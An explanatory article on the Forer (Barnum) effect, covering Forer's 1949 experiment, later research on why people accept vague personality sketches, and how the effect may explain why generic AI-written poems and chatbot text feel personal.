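# The Forer effect and why generic art can feel personal

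## What Forer found, and what is claimed about art

The Forer effect is people's tendency to accept a description that would fit almost anyone as an accurate description of themselves. In 1949 the American clinical psychologist Bertram Forer described a classroom demonstration of it in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*. Psychologists also call it the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. It accounts for part of the trust people place in horoscopes, handwriting analysis and some personality tests. Writers on AI have since used the same idea, with or without naming Forer, to explain why a generic poem, song or picture, now often made by a machine, can seem meant for one person in particular.

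### The classroom experiment

Forer worked at a Veterans Administration clinic in Los Angeles and was worried about his own profession. A graphologist in a night club had offered to read his handwriting. Forer declined and offered him a Rorschach inkblot test instead. In the friendly argument that followed, the graphologist said his work had a scientific basis because his clients confirmed his readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could make a reading blindfolded and get the same confirmation.

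Forer ran his experiment on his introductory psychology class. He had told the students about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a test built on a list of hobbies, reading matter, personal characteristics, job duties and the secret hopes of one's ideal person, and they asked to take it and have their personalities evaluated. At the next meeting, 39 students filled it in. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it, but all 39 sketches were identical. To keep the students from noticing, Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat them two places apart. The students also wanted the contents kept private, which suited him.

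Forer took most of the sketch's 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. They included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life." According to others, the student had a good deal of unused capacity, felt insecure behind a disciplined exterior, or was sociable at some times and reserved at others. After reading the sketch, the students turned it over and gave two ratings from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect): how well the test revealed personality, and how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their own personality. They then turned back to the sketch and marked each statement true, false or uncertain.

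Forer collected the papers and asked for a show of hands from students who thought the test had done a good job. Nearly all of them raised their hands. He then read out the first statement and asked who had found something similar on their own sheet. Everyone raised a hand, and the class burst out laughing. At least a third of the students asked for copies to try on their friends.

Forer printed the number of students who gave each rating but not the averages. The counts give a mean of 4.26 for the sketch and 4.31 for the test. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review of the research that followed, gives the sketch's score as 4.3. The last two columns below cover the 32 students who were present when Forer returned to the subject three weeks later.

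| Rating | Test, 39 students | Sketch, 39 students | Sketch, original ratings of the 32 | Sketch, as the 32 recalled their ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 25 | 18 | 12 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 4.31 | 4.26 | 4.34 | 4.06 |

On average, the students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Only two students accepted all 13, yet sixteen gave the sketch a 5, so at least fourteen rated it perfect despite rejecting or doubting part of it. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4.

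Retellings of the experiment tend to omit that the students made two judgments. They judged that the sketch described them, and by their own item-by-item marking it mostly did. They also judged that the test had found this out, which was false, since Forer had ignored their answers. Ratings of the sketch rose with the number of statements a student accepted, while ratings of the test showed no significant relation to that number. Forer concluded that approval of the test was all or nothing, with students endorsing the whole test once some minimum number of statements fitted them. The evidence for this is thin, because 38 of the 39 test ratings were a 4 or a 5, which left too little variation to reveal much of a relation. But the jump from "this fits me" to "whoever produced this has insight into me" is clear from the show of hands.

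Three weeks later Forer told the class that he had erased the names from their rating sheets, and asked them to write down their ratings from memory so that he could compare them with the quiz grades. This was a pretext, and he then matched each recalled rating with the original. Of the sixteen students who had given the sketch a 5, seven now remembered a 4 and one remembered a 3. Nobody remembered giving the sketch a higher rating than they had. Recalled ratings of the test hardly changed, with two higher and three lower. Forer thought the students had misremembered to protect their self-esteem. That may be right, but by then they knew about the trick and how the whole class had voted, so some may simply have reported the rating that now looked sensible. Forer did not have a class that had never learned of the trick, which would have been a useful comparison.

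Forer also had no comparison group for his main result. No students received a different sketch or were told that the sketch was for people in general. The experiment therefore shows that a class will accept such a description, but not how much of the acceptance came from the wording, the name at the top of the page, or the teacher who handed it out. Later researchers varied these things one at a time, and according to Dickson and Kelly, most of those who kept to Forer's basic design replicated his result.

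### Universal validity, personal validation and the name Barnum

In his 1949 paper, Forer said a statement has universal validity if it applies equally well to most or all of a population. Later writers call such a statement about a person a Barnum statement. Forer compared this to anatomy. Every vertebrate has two eyes, so having two eyes doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. He thought nearly all psychological traits were like this, present in everyone to some degree, and that people differ in how strong each trait is and how much it governs what they do. A sentence about a tendency to be self-critical leaves out the degree, so it is true of the reader but does little to distinguish them from other people.

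Personal validation means judging a test or a description correct because the person described agrees with it. The graphologist in the night club relied on it, and Forer complained that clinicians did too when they checked their conclusions by asking the client. When the statements are universally valid, the client's agreement is worthless as evidence, because the client would have agreed whatever the test showed, or with no test at all. Forer wanted predictions that differed from client to client, so that errors could be detected.

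The effect's other name, the "Barnum effect", traces back to a personality sketch older than Forer's experiment. Donald Paterson, a psychologist at Minnesota, had been entertaining luncheon clubs with this all-purpose sketch. Forer reprinted it in a footnote, adding that he had not known of it when he planned his demonstration. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, the text of an April 1955 address, Paterson's colleague Paul Meehl (1956) quotes Paterson's phrase "personality description after the manner of P. T. Barnum" and proposes "Barnum effect" as a term of abuse for a certain kind of clinical report. Such a report fits the patient because it is trivial, and its few risky inferences sit among assertions that are safe for almost any patient. Meehl's examples include telling colleagues that someone already known to be a psychiatric patient finds it hard to relate emotionally to other people, which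 adds little to what they knew. Meehl was criticizing how psychologists wrote reports, but the term now usually refers to readers' tendency to accept general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves.

The Forer effect is also called the Barnum effect, and sources explain the name in two ways. Dickson and Kelly say that the circus owner's formula for success was to have a little something for everybody. Cal State Fullerton's teaching page *The Barnum Effect* instead cites the line about a sucker being born every minute, though there is no evidence that Barnum ever said it. The first explanation, which is close to what Meehl had in mind, attributes the effect to a sketch that contains something for every reader, while the second attributes it to the reader's gullibility.

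### From the sketch to the poem

Here is a complete poem: "Old river forgets / stones remember the old path— / we pass, shaped by loss." Suppose a woman reads it in the month she clears out her late mother's house. To her, the river is the family, which has moved on, the stones are the rooms, and the last line is about her. None of this is in the poem, which leaves out what was lost, when, and by whom. A man getting over a divorce could fit it to his own life just as closely. The claim about art is that the poem feels personal to her because of the Forer effect, since its lines fit nearly anyone and she fills in the details from her own life.

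The haiku was written by a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In *On The Subject Of AI Poetry*, the programmer Ian Bicking (2025) says he asked the model for something "incredibly deep and insightful" and told it nothing about himself or any other reader. The river is a stock image, listed with shadows, echoes and whispers in two writers' catalog of images that AI prose relies on, which Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* reproduces. Bicking compares finding meaning in the haiku to casting the I Ching, the Chinese divination text in which a chance procedure selects a passage and the inquirer works out how it applies. He writes that the poem is "at best a prompt, not a statement", and that the reader has to assemble any meaning from it.

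Bicking does not extend this view of the haiku to everything a model writes. The same essay contains a longer poem that he got from a model by setting the emotional tone, steering it away from clichés and picking the ideas that connected with him. He finds meaning in that poem because he put some there, though he compares the work to sifting and denies having written the poem. His view of the haiku therefore rests on how little anyone put into it, not merely on the fact that a machine produced the words.

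In *How much of AI's recent success is due to the Forer Effect?*, the blogger Terence Eden had applied the idea to chatbots in February 2023. His example is the opinion that Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave of a journalist, Martin Bryant. The chatbot praised Bryant's expertise in technology and media, then said he sometimes makes unfair generalizations and could be more open to other viewpoints. Eden asks readers to reread the criticism as if it were about them, and it fits them too. He says reading chatbot text can feel like a psychic's cold reading, in which a performer appears to know a stranger by making general remarks and watching the response.

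The example only partly supports Eden's conclusion. The praise includes details specific to Bryant, such as a joke he had tweeted about aliens invading Earth, that most readers could not apply to themselves. Eden also describes chatbots as stringing together "meaningless sentences" to which human brains ascribe meaning. But the sentence about open-mindedness is a clear, mildly insulting criticism, and Eden's readers can consider whether it applies to them only because they understand it.

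This can happen without machines. Jonah Berger, who studies marketing at the Wharton School, counted how often the word "you" occurs in song lyrics and asked people how much they liked the songs. He explains in Wharton Global Youth's *Marketing Research Snapshot* that a listener who hears "I Will Always Love You" thinks of someone in their own life. Forer had noticed something similar among students of abnormal psychology, who tend to find their own problems in the textbook even though it isn't written to flatter them.

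A large difference between the sketch and the haiku is that Forer falsely told his students the sketch came from their answers. The haiku comes with no such claim, and the woman who sees her mother in it need not believe that anyone knew about her mother. She makes the students' mistake only if she also concludes that the poet, or the machine, understood her.

### Relevance, meaning and worth

People who explain art this way often make several claims at once. The most modest is that felt relevance comes from the audience. Felt relevance is a person's report that a text or picture speaks to their own life, whatever the cause. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), a study based on interviews and social media posts, states that generic statements feel personally meaningful because people "project their own experiences onto them". An experiment can test this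 causal claim, for instance by giving people texts written for somebody else.

The claim that the audience supplies a work's meaning is a different one. It concerns what a work means, and whether it means anything until someone interprets it. Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026) make a scholarly version of this claim in *The question of AI authorship*. They start from the Italian critic Umberto Eco's view that a work of art stays open and that each recipient completes it from his or her own perspective. They suggest that AI-generated writing may fit this description even more radically than human writing, because it "compels the reader to supply interpretive coherence". Their argument doesn't require the reader to feel personally addressed. For example, a critic can work out a coherent reading of a poem about whaling without finding anything of his own life in it.

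How relevant a statement feels can also vary while its meaning stays the same. Of Forer's 39 students, 28 marked the statement about security as true of themselves and 7 marked it false. Both groups understood the sentence equally well, but each student judged it against their own life.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because we use "meaning" both for what a sentence says and for how much a song matters to someone. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), another study of Chinese users who consult chatbots as oracles, says that users take part in "the meaning-making process" when they map the output onto their own situations, and calls this a classic case of the Barnum effect. The study describes people finding a text relevant, which does not settle whether the text meant anything beforehand.

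People make two opposite claims about machine art. One is that it is worthless. In January 2023, in *Issue #218* of his letters to fans, the songwriter Nick Cave printed a lyric that ChatGPT had written in his style. The chorus begins "I am the sinner, I am the saint" and continues through darkness and light, hunter and prey, so some part of it should fit any listener. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by musician Nick Cave on AI-generated lyrics* quotes him calling such work "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human". Johnstone (2026), in *Saying You Listen To AI Music*, denies that AI can make music at all, because she sees music as an artist carrying something from inside herself to an audience.

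Others hold that machine art is as good as any other. Johnstone rejects their usual argument, which is that a friend who hates AI loved an AI song, and that if nobody can tell the difference, there is no difference. The economist Tyler Cowen said on a podcast that language models already write poems as good as the median poem by Pablo Neruda, the Chilean Nobel laureate. An unhappy essayist in Wisdom of Crowds took this to imply that the poet's existence is irrelevant and only the effect of the words on the reader matters.

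Falltide's *The Authorlessness of AI Art* accepts that an AI picture may evoke a feeling but objects that it does not transmit one. That is a flaw only if transmitting feeling is part of what art is for. Someone who thinks only the effect on the audience counts can accept the same description and see nothing wrong with the picture. Both sides can agree that the audience supplied the feeling, but they disagree about what makes art valuable. Forer's experiment doesn't settle that disagreement, because his students rated only how well a sketch described them.

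## Why a vague statement fits almost everyone

The wording of Forer's sketch partly explains his result. There are several reliable ways to write a sentence about a reader that the reader will accept, even when the writer knows nothing about them.

### Four kinds of Barnum statement

Dickson and Kelly list four kinds of Barnum statement, with examples, from a 1955 paper by the American psychologist Norman Sundberg. One kind is simply vague. "You enjoy a certain amount of change and variety in life" doesn't specify the amount, so it is false only for someone who enjoys no change at all. Forer's sketch included a very similar sentence, which 37 of his 39 students marked true.

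A double-headed statement joins a trait to something like its opposite, as in "you are generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times." Both halves can be true of the same person because "generally" and "at times" describe different times. A cheerful reader recognizes the first half, while a reader who has had a bad month recognizes the second.

Other statements describe what is typical of the reader's group. "You find that study is not always easy" is safe to tell a student but would be odd to tell a retired dentist. The writer has to know who the audience is, but doesn't need to know anything about any one member. Paterson's all-purpose sketch, which Forer reprinted, described luncheon-club audiences as liking sports but spending more time reading the sports page than playing. That presumably fit most of them.

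Sundberg's remaining kind is the favorable statement, such as "you are forceful and well-liked by others." Plenty of people are not forceful, so the wording does little to make the statement true. Readers accept it more because they like flattery.

A statement can be both flattering and vague. Forer told his students that they took pride in thinking independently and wanted proof before accepting what others said. This compliment is vague because it sets no standard for independence. Even more of the students accepted his statement about being self-critical, though it isn't much of a compliment.

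### True of everyone, or true for each reader in a different way

Dickson and Kelly report that several later psychologists thought it too simple to say that people accept such statements because they are true of almost everyone. These psychologists argued that some statements succeed because each reader can interpret the wording in their own way.

One item in the sketch is that the student sometimes has serious doubts about having made the right decision. This means much the same thing to every reader, and nearly every reader has had such doubts. Readers may also be right to agree that they have a great deal of unused capacity, but they can take this to mean different things. One student may think of the piano lessons she gave up at twelve, and another of the grades he could get if he worked.

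Research on how people rate their own abilities has dealt with the same problem. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said that they did above-average work. They call this impossible in the main text, but add in a footnote that if professors define good work differently, most of them can be above average by their own definitions. People largely agree on what punctuality means, which leaves less room for this, and the research found no discernible bias in how people rated their own punctuality.

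In Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects*, the writer's father thought good driving meant caution, while the writer's son, who brakes late, thinks it means quick reactions. Each would call himself the better driver. According to the article, people overrate themselves much less once the term is clearly defined.

The five studies in *Idiosyncratic trait definitions* found a similar pattern with words for personality. People who called themselves dominant tended to define dominance by its desirable behaviors, while others stressed the undesirable ones. Their self-ratings also shifted when researchers drew their attention to good or bad examples of dominant behavior.

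These studies suggest a way to sort Barnum statements, although they were not about them. A researcher could make the vague word specific and see whether people still agree. Most people would probably still accept "you have sometimes regretted a decision," but many who accepted "unused capacity" might no longer agree if the sentence specified mathematics. A statement that people still accept is true of nearly everyone, but if many stop agreeing, they had been supplying the specifics themselves, which is closer to what happens with a poem.

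### How much an acceptance reveals

Forer counted the answers to each of his 13 statements separately. The acceptance rate, the share of people who say a statement is true of them, varied a good deal.

| Statement, shortened | True | False | Uncertain | Information in a "true" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to be self-critical | 38 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Sometimes seriously doubts own decisions | 38 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
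| Likes some change, dislikes restrictions | 37 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Disciplined outside, insecure inside | 35 | 3 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Has found it unwise to be too frank | 35 | 2 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Takes pride in independent thinking | 34 | 3 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Sometimes sociable, sometimes reserved | 34 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Can generally make up for weaknesses | 31 | 0 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Needs to be liked and admired | 28 | 4 | 7 | 0.48 |
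| Has security as a major goal | 28 | 7 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Has much unused capacity | 23 | 1 | 15 | 0.76 |
| Has had problems with sexual adjustment | 18 | 9 | 12 | 1.12 |
| Has some unrealistic aspirations | 12 | 9 | 18 | 1.70 |

The last column converts each acceptance rate into information with the formula −log2(rate). An answer that halves the number of candidates gives one bit. Suppose you want to know which of the 39 students filled in a particular sheet. Learning that the student admits to being self-critical rules out only one of them, which gives −log2(38/39), or about 0.04 bits. Learning that the student admits to unrealistic aspirations leaves only 12 candidates, which gives −log2(12/39), or about 1.7 bits, roughly 45 times as much. Identifying a single student takes 5.3 bits.

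If a student's answers are independent of one another, their bits can be added. The top eight statements in the table total 1.2 bits, so a student who agrees with all eight reveals less than one who agrees only with the statement about unrealistic aspirations.

A statement could have a low acceptance rate because many students were uncertain about it, even if few thought it was wrong. When told that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, twice as many students were uncertain as disagreed. Only one student denied having much unused capacity, but fifteen could not tell. Both claims are hard to check, which may be why some students were uncertain.

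The rates also come from one class in the 1940s. Davis (2005), in *A new look at an old phenomenon*, collected 441 statements from astrology books and asked 386 people whether each described them. Davis counted a statement as a Barnum statement if more than 72.5% of the men and more than 72.5% of the women accepted it, and 150 met that standard. Most of Forer's original 13 statements fell short of it when Davis examined them, although more than 72.5% of Forer's own class had accepted eight of them. Forer's students thought they were reading their test results, which may explain part of the gap. Davis also found that acceptance was strongly related to how socially desirable a statement was and to how far people thought it was true of everyone.

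### Agreement as evidence of tailoring

Meehl used simple algebra to work out how far a psychological test result can be trusted. In his example, one patient in ten has brain damage, and a test comes out positive for 80% of the patients who have it and 15% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, the test gives 80 correct positives and 135 false ones, so a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right.

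Very common traits cause a different problem. For a trait that most people have, Meehl showed that using the test reduces the total number of errors only if

P < q2 / (q1 + q2)

where P is the proportion of people with the trait, q1 is the share of them that the test misses, and q2 is the share of people without the trait whom the test correctly clears. With the same 80% and 15%, the limit is 0.85/1.05, or about 81%. Now suppose that 38 people in 39 are self-critical. A psychologist who says so to every client, without testing anybody, will be wrong 2.6% of the time. One who goes by the test will be wrong about 20% of the time. A psychologist who mainly wants to avoid mistakes therefore has a good reason to write trivial reports.

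The client wants to know whether the writer tailored the sketch, that is, shaped it with real information about the client. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the client's agreement with the sketch supports tailoring. It is the probability that the client would agree with a tailored sketch, divided by the probability that the client would agree with a stock one. If the ratio is 1, the client's agreement is no evidence either way.

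To calculate it, assume that people accept each statement in a tailored sketch with probability 0.95. For the stock sketch, the class average of 10.2 acceptances gives a rate of 0.787. Assume too that the answers are independent, and count "uncertain" as a rejection. For a student with ten acceptances and three rejections, which is close to the class average, the ratio is

(0.95/0.787)^10 × (0.05/0.213)^3 ≈ 6.57 × 0.0129 ≈ 0.085

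So this pattern of answers is about twelve times as likely with a stock sketch as with a tailored one. A student who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the sketch was tailored at about 8%. Yet ten out of thirteen feels like a good score, and most of Forer's students took a similar score as a sign that the test worked.

A rejection is much stronger evidence against tailoring than an acceptance is for it. Each acceptance multiplies the ratio by 1.21 and each rejection by 0.23, so it takes nearly eight acceptances to offset one rejection. With twelve acceptances and one rejection the ratio is 2.2, and with thirteen acceptances it is 11.6. Nine students in Forer's class accepted twelve or thirteen statements, so by this calculation they had some evidence that the statements were tailored to them, although they were not.

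Only the 0.787 in the ratio comes from data, and Forer's tables are slightly inconsistent about it. His item counts give 0.771, which changes the ratio only to 0.084. The 0.95 is invented, and the ratio depends heavily on it. Replacing it with 0.85 raises the ratio to 0.75, which is hardly evidence of anything. But no value would make ten acceptances out of thirteen good evidence for tailoring, because that result is most probable when the acceptance rate is 10/13, or 0.77, and the stock sketch's rate is already close to that. The highest possible ratio is about 1.01.

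A rate of 0.95 may also be too high for tailored sketches. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1984 experiment in which Harris and Greene gave students both stock descriptions and descriptions based on their actual scores on a personality inventory. The students rated the stock descriptions as more accurate, though less individual. Real test results contain claims that could be wrong, and a student may disagree with some of them.

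The independence assumption holds up fairly well in Forer's data. The number of statements a student accepted varied somewhat more than independent answers would predict, with a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 1.3, and most of the excess came from the one student who accepted only five. Using one acceptance rate for all 13 statements is a bigger simplification. If each stock statement has its own rate from the table, and a student rejects the three that the class accepted least, the ratio falls from 0.085 to about 0.002, because those are the rejections we would expect with a stock sketch.

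### From a statement to a line of verse

A line of verse usually makes no claim about the reader, so there is nothing to mark true or false. The reader has to find something in his or her own life that the line fits. A simple model of this gives the reader k memories, each with the same chance p of fitting the line. The chance that none of them fits is (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one match is

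1 − (1−p)^k

The haiku that Bicking got from a language model ends with the line "we pass, shaped by loss." If that line fits one memory in a hundred, a reader with 300 memories to draw on has a 95% chance of a match. A line about a father's brown suitcase left on a station platform in the snow might fit only one memory in ten thousand, which would give the same reader a 3% chance.

Adding details lowers p quickly. Suppose that each detail in a line fits one memory in ten, independently of the others. With two details, p is 0.01 and 95% of readers find a match. A third detail cuts this to 26%, and a fourth to 3%. Readers would need about 30,000 memories each for 95% of them to find a match with four details. But a poet with a large audience can still reach some readers. If 1,000 people read the line about the suitcase, about 30 of them will have a memory that fits, and those may be the people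 who write to the poet.

The values for k and p are assumptions, chosen to show how fast the chance of a match falls as a line becomes more specific. The model also treats readers as more alike than they are. A woman clearing out her mother's house has dozens of memories that fit a line about loss, while a lucky nineteen-year-old may have hardly any. When matches are concentrated in some readers like this, fewer readers have at least one than the formula predicts for the same average p. But readers can also stretch a line to suit a memory, as the two drivers did with "good driver," which raises p.

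The model also simplifies by counting only the memories that fit. Davies (2003), in *Confirmatory Bias in the Evaluation of Personality Descriptions*, tested what happens when people look for memories that don't fit. He gave Forer's 13 statements to 85 students and said they were for a new questionnaire, so nobody thought they were test results. One group wrote down examples from their own past that were consistent with each statement, a second wrote down inconsistent examples, a third wrote down both, and a fourth wrote nothing. All the students then rated how accurately each statement described them, from 1 to 10.

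| What the students wrote down | Mean accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| Only consistent examples | 7.70 |
| Both kinds | 7.15 |
| Nothing | 7.06 |
| Only inconsistent examples | 5.96 |

The students who looked for inconsistent examples found about three per statement without much trouble. But people tend to think of consistent examples first. In the group that wrote down both kinds, the first example was consistent 64% of the time, and students gave an average of 2.69 consistent examples and 1.64 inconsistent ones per statement.

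The order in which people recalled examples also affected their ratings. In a further experiment with the same statements, Davies had some students list all their consistent examples first and others list the inconsistent ones first. The mean ratings were 7.29 and 6.19, respectively. Davies attributed the difference to one kind of example making the other harder to recall. Tiredness could have produced the same result, so he ran another version with questions from a neuroticism scale, allowing 90 seconds for each kind of example. The order still made a difference. A reader who starts with a memory that fits is therefore less likely to think of one that doesn't, an effect the formula doesn't include.

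Readers have even less reason to look for exceptions to a poem. A happy memory counts against the statement that you are insecure inside, but it doesn't make "we pass, shaped by loss" false. Inconsistent examples lowered ratings in Davies's experiments, but they may have little effect on how people respond to poems, which he did not test.

However, people's experiences limit what support they can find for a description, as the model assumes. Davies also gave students descriptions based on a personality test they had taken about four weeks earlier. Half got their real results, and the other half got the same kind of description with every score reversed. None of them guessed where the statements came from. On average, they rated the real descriptions 6.80 and the reversed ones 5.40, and those who were looking for consistent examples found more of them for the real descriptions.

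The formula also gives every match the same weight, whether the memory is of a lost umbrella or a dead mother. How relevant a line feels presumably depends a great deal on which memory it matches, and it may also depend on how unlikely the match seemed. Dickson and Kelly mention the idea that one or two stunningly accurate statements can lead a person to accept the rest of a sketch. If poems work in a similar way, the line about the suitcase could mean more to its 30 readers than the line about loss means to the 950 who can match it to a memory.

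## What makes a person accept a vague statement as their own

People rate the same sketch higher in some settings than in others, so its wording cannot fully explain why they accept it. Forer told everyone in his class the same story about where the sketch came from. Later psychologists varied either the story or how flattering the sketch was, while keeping the other the same.

### The "for you" label

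In 1972 the psychologists Snyder and Larson made a comparison that Forer had not. They gave everyone the same general sketch, but told one group it was specifically for them and another that it was generally true of people. Both groups rated how accurately it described their own personality, and the first group gave it higher ratings. Dickson and Kelly list six later publications that report the same result, four of them by Snyder and his co-workers.

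Hyman (1977), in *Cold Reading*, gives typical ratings from these studies on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). People who think the sketch is true of everyone rate it between 3 and 4, and people who think it is about them personally rate it around 4.5. Believing the sketch is personal adds about half a point to a point and a half, but people find it a fair description of themselves even without that belief.

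Snyder also tested the label with astrology. One group heard that the text was true of people in general, a second gave the year and month of their birth, and a third gave the day as well. All three read the same passage from an astrology book. People thought it fitted them better when they had given a more exact birth date, although nobody had used the date. Hyman gives the groups' average ratings as 3.2, 3.76 and 4.98. The last figure would mean that almost everyone gave the top mark, so it may be a misprint, but *L'effet Barnum*, a master's thesis from Quebec (Danis, 1980), also reports that the three groups differed significantly and in that order.

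Two studies found no significant effect of the label. In Collins, Dmitruk and Ranney's study, the difference was still in the usual direction. Hinrichsen and Bradley matched their groups on how much they valued psychological tests, then gave each group a different test. The "for you" ratings were slightly higher for three of the four tests. All the groups rated the sketch between good and excellent, so the label had little room to raise the ratings. These results give some reason to doubt that the effect is always large, but little reason to doubt that it exists.

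It is less clear why the label works. People who think a sketch is about them may search harder for memories that fit it, and Davies's students gave higher ratings after listing examples that fitted. But the label studies recorded people's ratings and not their thoughts as they read.

### Flattering and unflattering sketches

Sundberg had two judges review the sketches from his 1955 study. The sketches that people accepted most readily had five favorable statements for every unfavorable one, while the least accepted had two for every unfavorable one. Later researchers deliberately wrote favorable and unfavorable sketches, and nearly all of them found that people preferred the favorable ones. The exception was a 1973 study in which judges scored people's comments on the sketch. When two other teams repeated it and let people give their own ratings, people preferred the favorable sketch.

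Danis gave 44 psychology students a fake 50-question personality test. A week later, each student received one of two personality sketches with their name, age and sex at the top. The sketches covered the same 11 themes, one in favorable terms and the other in unfavorable terms. The students rated each statement on a nine-point scale, first for how well it described them and then for how well it described most people.

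| Sketch | Describes me | Describes most people |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 7.29 | 5.70 |
| Unfavorable | 4.93 | 4.73 |

The students who read the favorable sketch thought it fitted them much better than it fitted other people, while those who read the unfavorable one thought it fitted them and others almost equally well. Danis paraphrases their attitude as "I'm like that, but everyone is like that."

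People might accept favorable statements more readily because those statements are true of more people. To check this, Snyder and Shenkel asked a separate group of students how well the favorable and unfavorable statements described people in general. The students rated the favorable ones as truer, and once the researchers adjusted for this, favorability no longer had a significant effect on acceptance. Danis objects that students judging "people in general" may think of themselves, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it was supposed to isolate. In her own data, the two sketches didn't differ significantly in how well they described most people, yet the favorable one scored 2.36 points higher as a self-description.

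In the 1950s, Hyman and his students built personality sketches from statements that at least 80% of Harvard students accepted as their own. Another group of students sorted these statements by whether they were desirable or undesirable, and by whether they seemed true of most students or only a few. The most successful sketches were about three-quarters desirable statements that seemed true of only a few students and one-quarter undesirable statements that seemed true of most. Hyman thought the criticism made the rest plausible. Forer's sketch has some of this mixture, since it compliments the reader's independent thinking and also calls them insecure inside. But Hyman doesn't give the ratings, so it is hard to say how much the mixture helps.

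*Students' sophistication level and confidence in testing procedures predicts susceptibility* (Rutledge, 1995) found no difference in ratings between Forer's sketch and a more flattering version. This is weak evidence against an effect of flattery, because the study had only 35 students, neither version was unfavorable, and the ratings were already close to 80 out of 100.

### Who wrote the sketch, and by what method

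Researchers have mostly not found that people believe a psychologist more readily than a student, or an inkblot test more readily than a joke questionnaire. The averages below all come from Dickson and Kelly. They are comparable only within a row, because the rating scales may differ between studies.

| What people thought about the sketch | Average ratings | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
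| From a projective test, an interview or an objective test | 4.54, 4.36, 4.22 | Yes |
| From a valid test or a satirical one | 4.06, 3.84 | No |
| From a drawing test described as valid or as invalid | 4.29, 3.55 | No |
| By a psychologist or an inexperienced student | 4.38, 4.05 | No |
| By a clinical psychologist or a graduate student | 4.6, 4.6 | No |
| By a psychologist or a computer | 3.48, 3.48 | No |

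A projective test, such as the Rorschach, asks people to respond to something ambiguous, while an objective test has fixed answers. Dickson and Kelly found a weak tendency for people to rate personality sketches higher when they are said to come from projective tests. In one study that found no significant difference in rated accuracy, people still thought the same sketch had more depth when it was attributed to the Rorschach than to a questionnaire.

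The groups in these studies were often too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 29 people took part in the comparison of a valid test with a satirical one. If their ratings varied as much as those in Forer's class, the averages would have had to differ by nearly 0.6 of a point to reach significance. That is about the size of the smaller effects of the "for you" label. Still, the people who took the satirical test rated their sketch fairly high, at 3.84 on average.

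The source's status matters more when a personality sketch is unfavorable. In 1976, Halperin and colleagues gave people favorable or unfavorable sketches from one of three sources: a psychologist with a doctorate who ran a mental health center and edited a journal, a graduate student with a master's degree, or an undergraduate with a technician's experience. People accepted the favorable sketch equally from all three, but they accepted the unfavorable one less from the undergraduate.

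Other studies found no effect of status, but some may not have created a real difference in status. *Experimenter Prestige and Feedback Related to Acceptance of Genuine Personality Interpretations* (Bradley and Bradley, 1977) found that prestige did not change how people rated descriptions that came from their real test results. But according to Danis, the people in that study didn't rate the psychologist as significantly more competent than the student. Rosen's 1975 study avoided this problem. People had more confidence in a psychologist than in an astrologer, yet they accepted the same sketch equally from both.

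The early studies also compared computers with people, and found no significant difference. Snyder and Larson gave some people a printout and others a handwritten sketch, and found only a slight preference for the printout. In a 1975 study by Orpen and Jamotte, a computer and a psychologist got the same average, 3.48. Dickson and Kelly give 2.37 for a third source, a fellow student, and say this didn't differ significantly either. With 29 people in each group, a gap of more than a point should have been significant, so the 2.37 is probably a misprint.

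Danis had half of her students take the fake test at a computer terminal, while the others took it on paper and got a handwritten sketch. She expected the computer's prestige to make criticism easier to accept. Averaged across ratings for oneself and for other people, the sketches scored 5.69 from the computer and 5.63 from the human. The unfavorable sketch scored 5.04 from the computer and 4.62 from the human, but the difference was not significant. From her analysis of variance, the uncertainty in the overall comparison is about 0.6 points either way, so she could have missed a small effect of the computer, but not one as large as the 1.66-point effect of flattery on the same measure.

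Distrust of computers didn't make a difference in Rutledge's study either. Before the experiment, his students rated their trust in computers to interpret a personality test at 4.9 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for a psychologist with a doctorate. They then rated the sketches about equally, whichever source they thought had interpreted their answers.

### Training and trust

Gullible people don't seem to be especially prone to the Forer effect, although Forer's subtitle called his experiment a demonstration of gullibility. Danis cites a 1976 study in which very trusting and less trusting people accepted general sketches to the same degree. Most studies have also found no difference between men and women. In a 1965 study by Mosher, however, people with a strong need for approval accepted favorable sketches more than other people did and unfavorable ones less, though the correlations were only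 about 0.3.

Training in psychology makes people somewhat less likely to accept a vague statement as their own. In 1977 Greene found that seniors majoring in psychology gave personality sketches lower ratings than less advanced students minoring in the subject did. In an earlier study, psychiatric residents were less likely than undergraduates to accept Forer's statements as true of themselves, but just as likely to say they were true of other people. Experience of judging people at work may not have the same effect. Stagner found in 1958 that personnel managers and industrial supervisors accepted such sketches as readily as college students did.

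Training may help people notice when a personality sketch contains little information. When Schroeder and Lesyk asked people to judge how informative and useful sketches were, first-year psychology students gave similar ratings to a stock sketch and one based on real test results, while clinical psychology students rated the real one higher.

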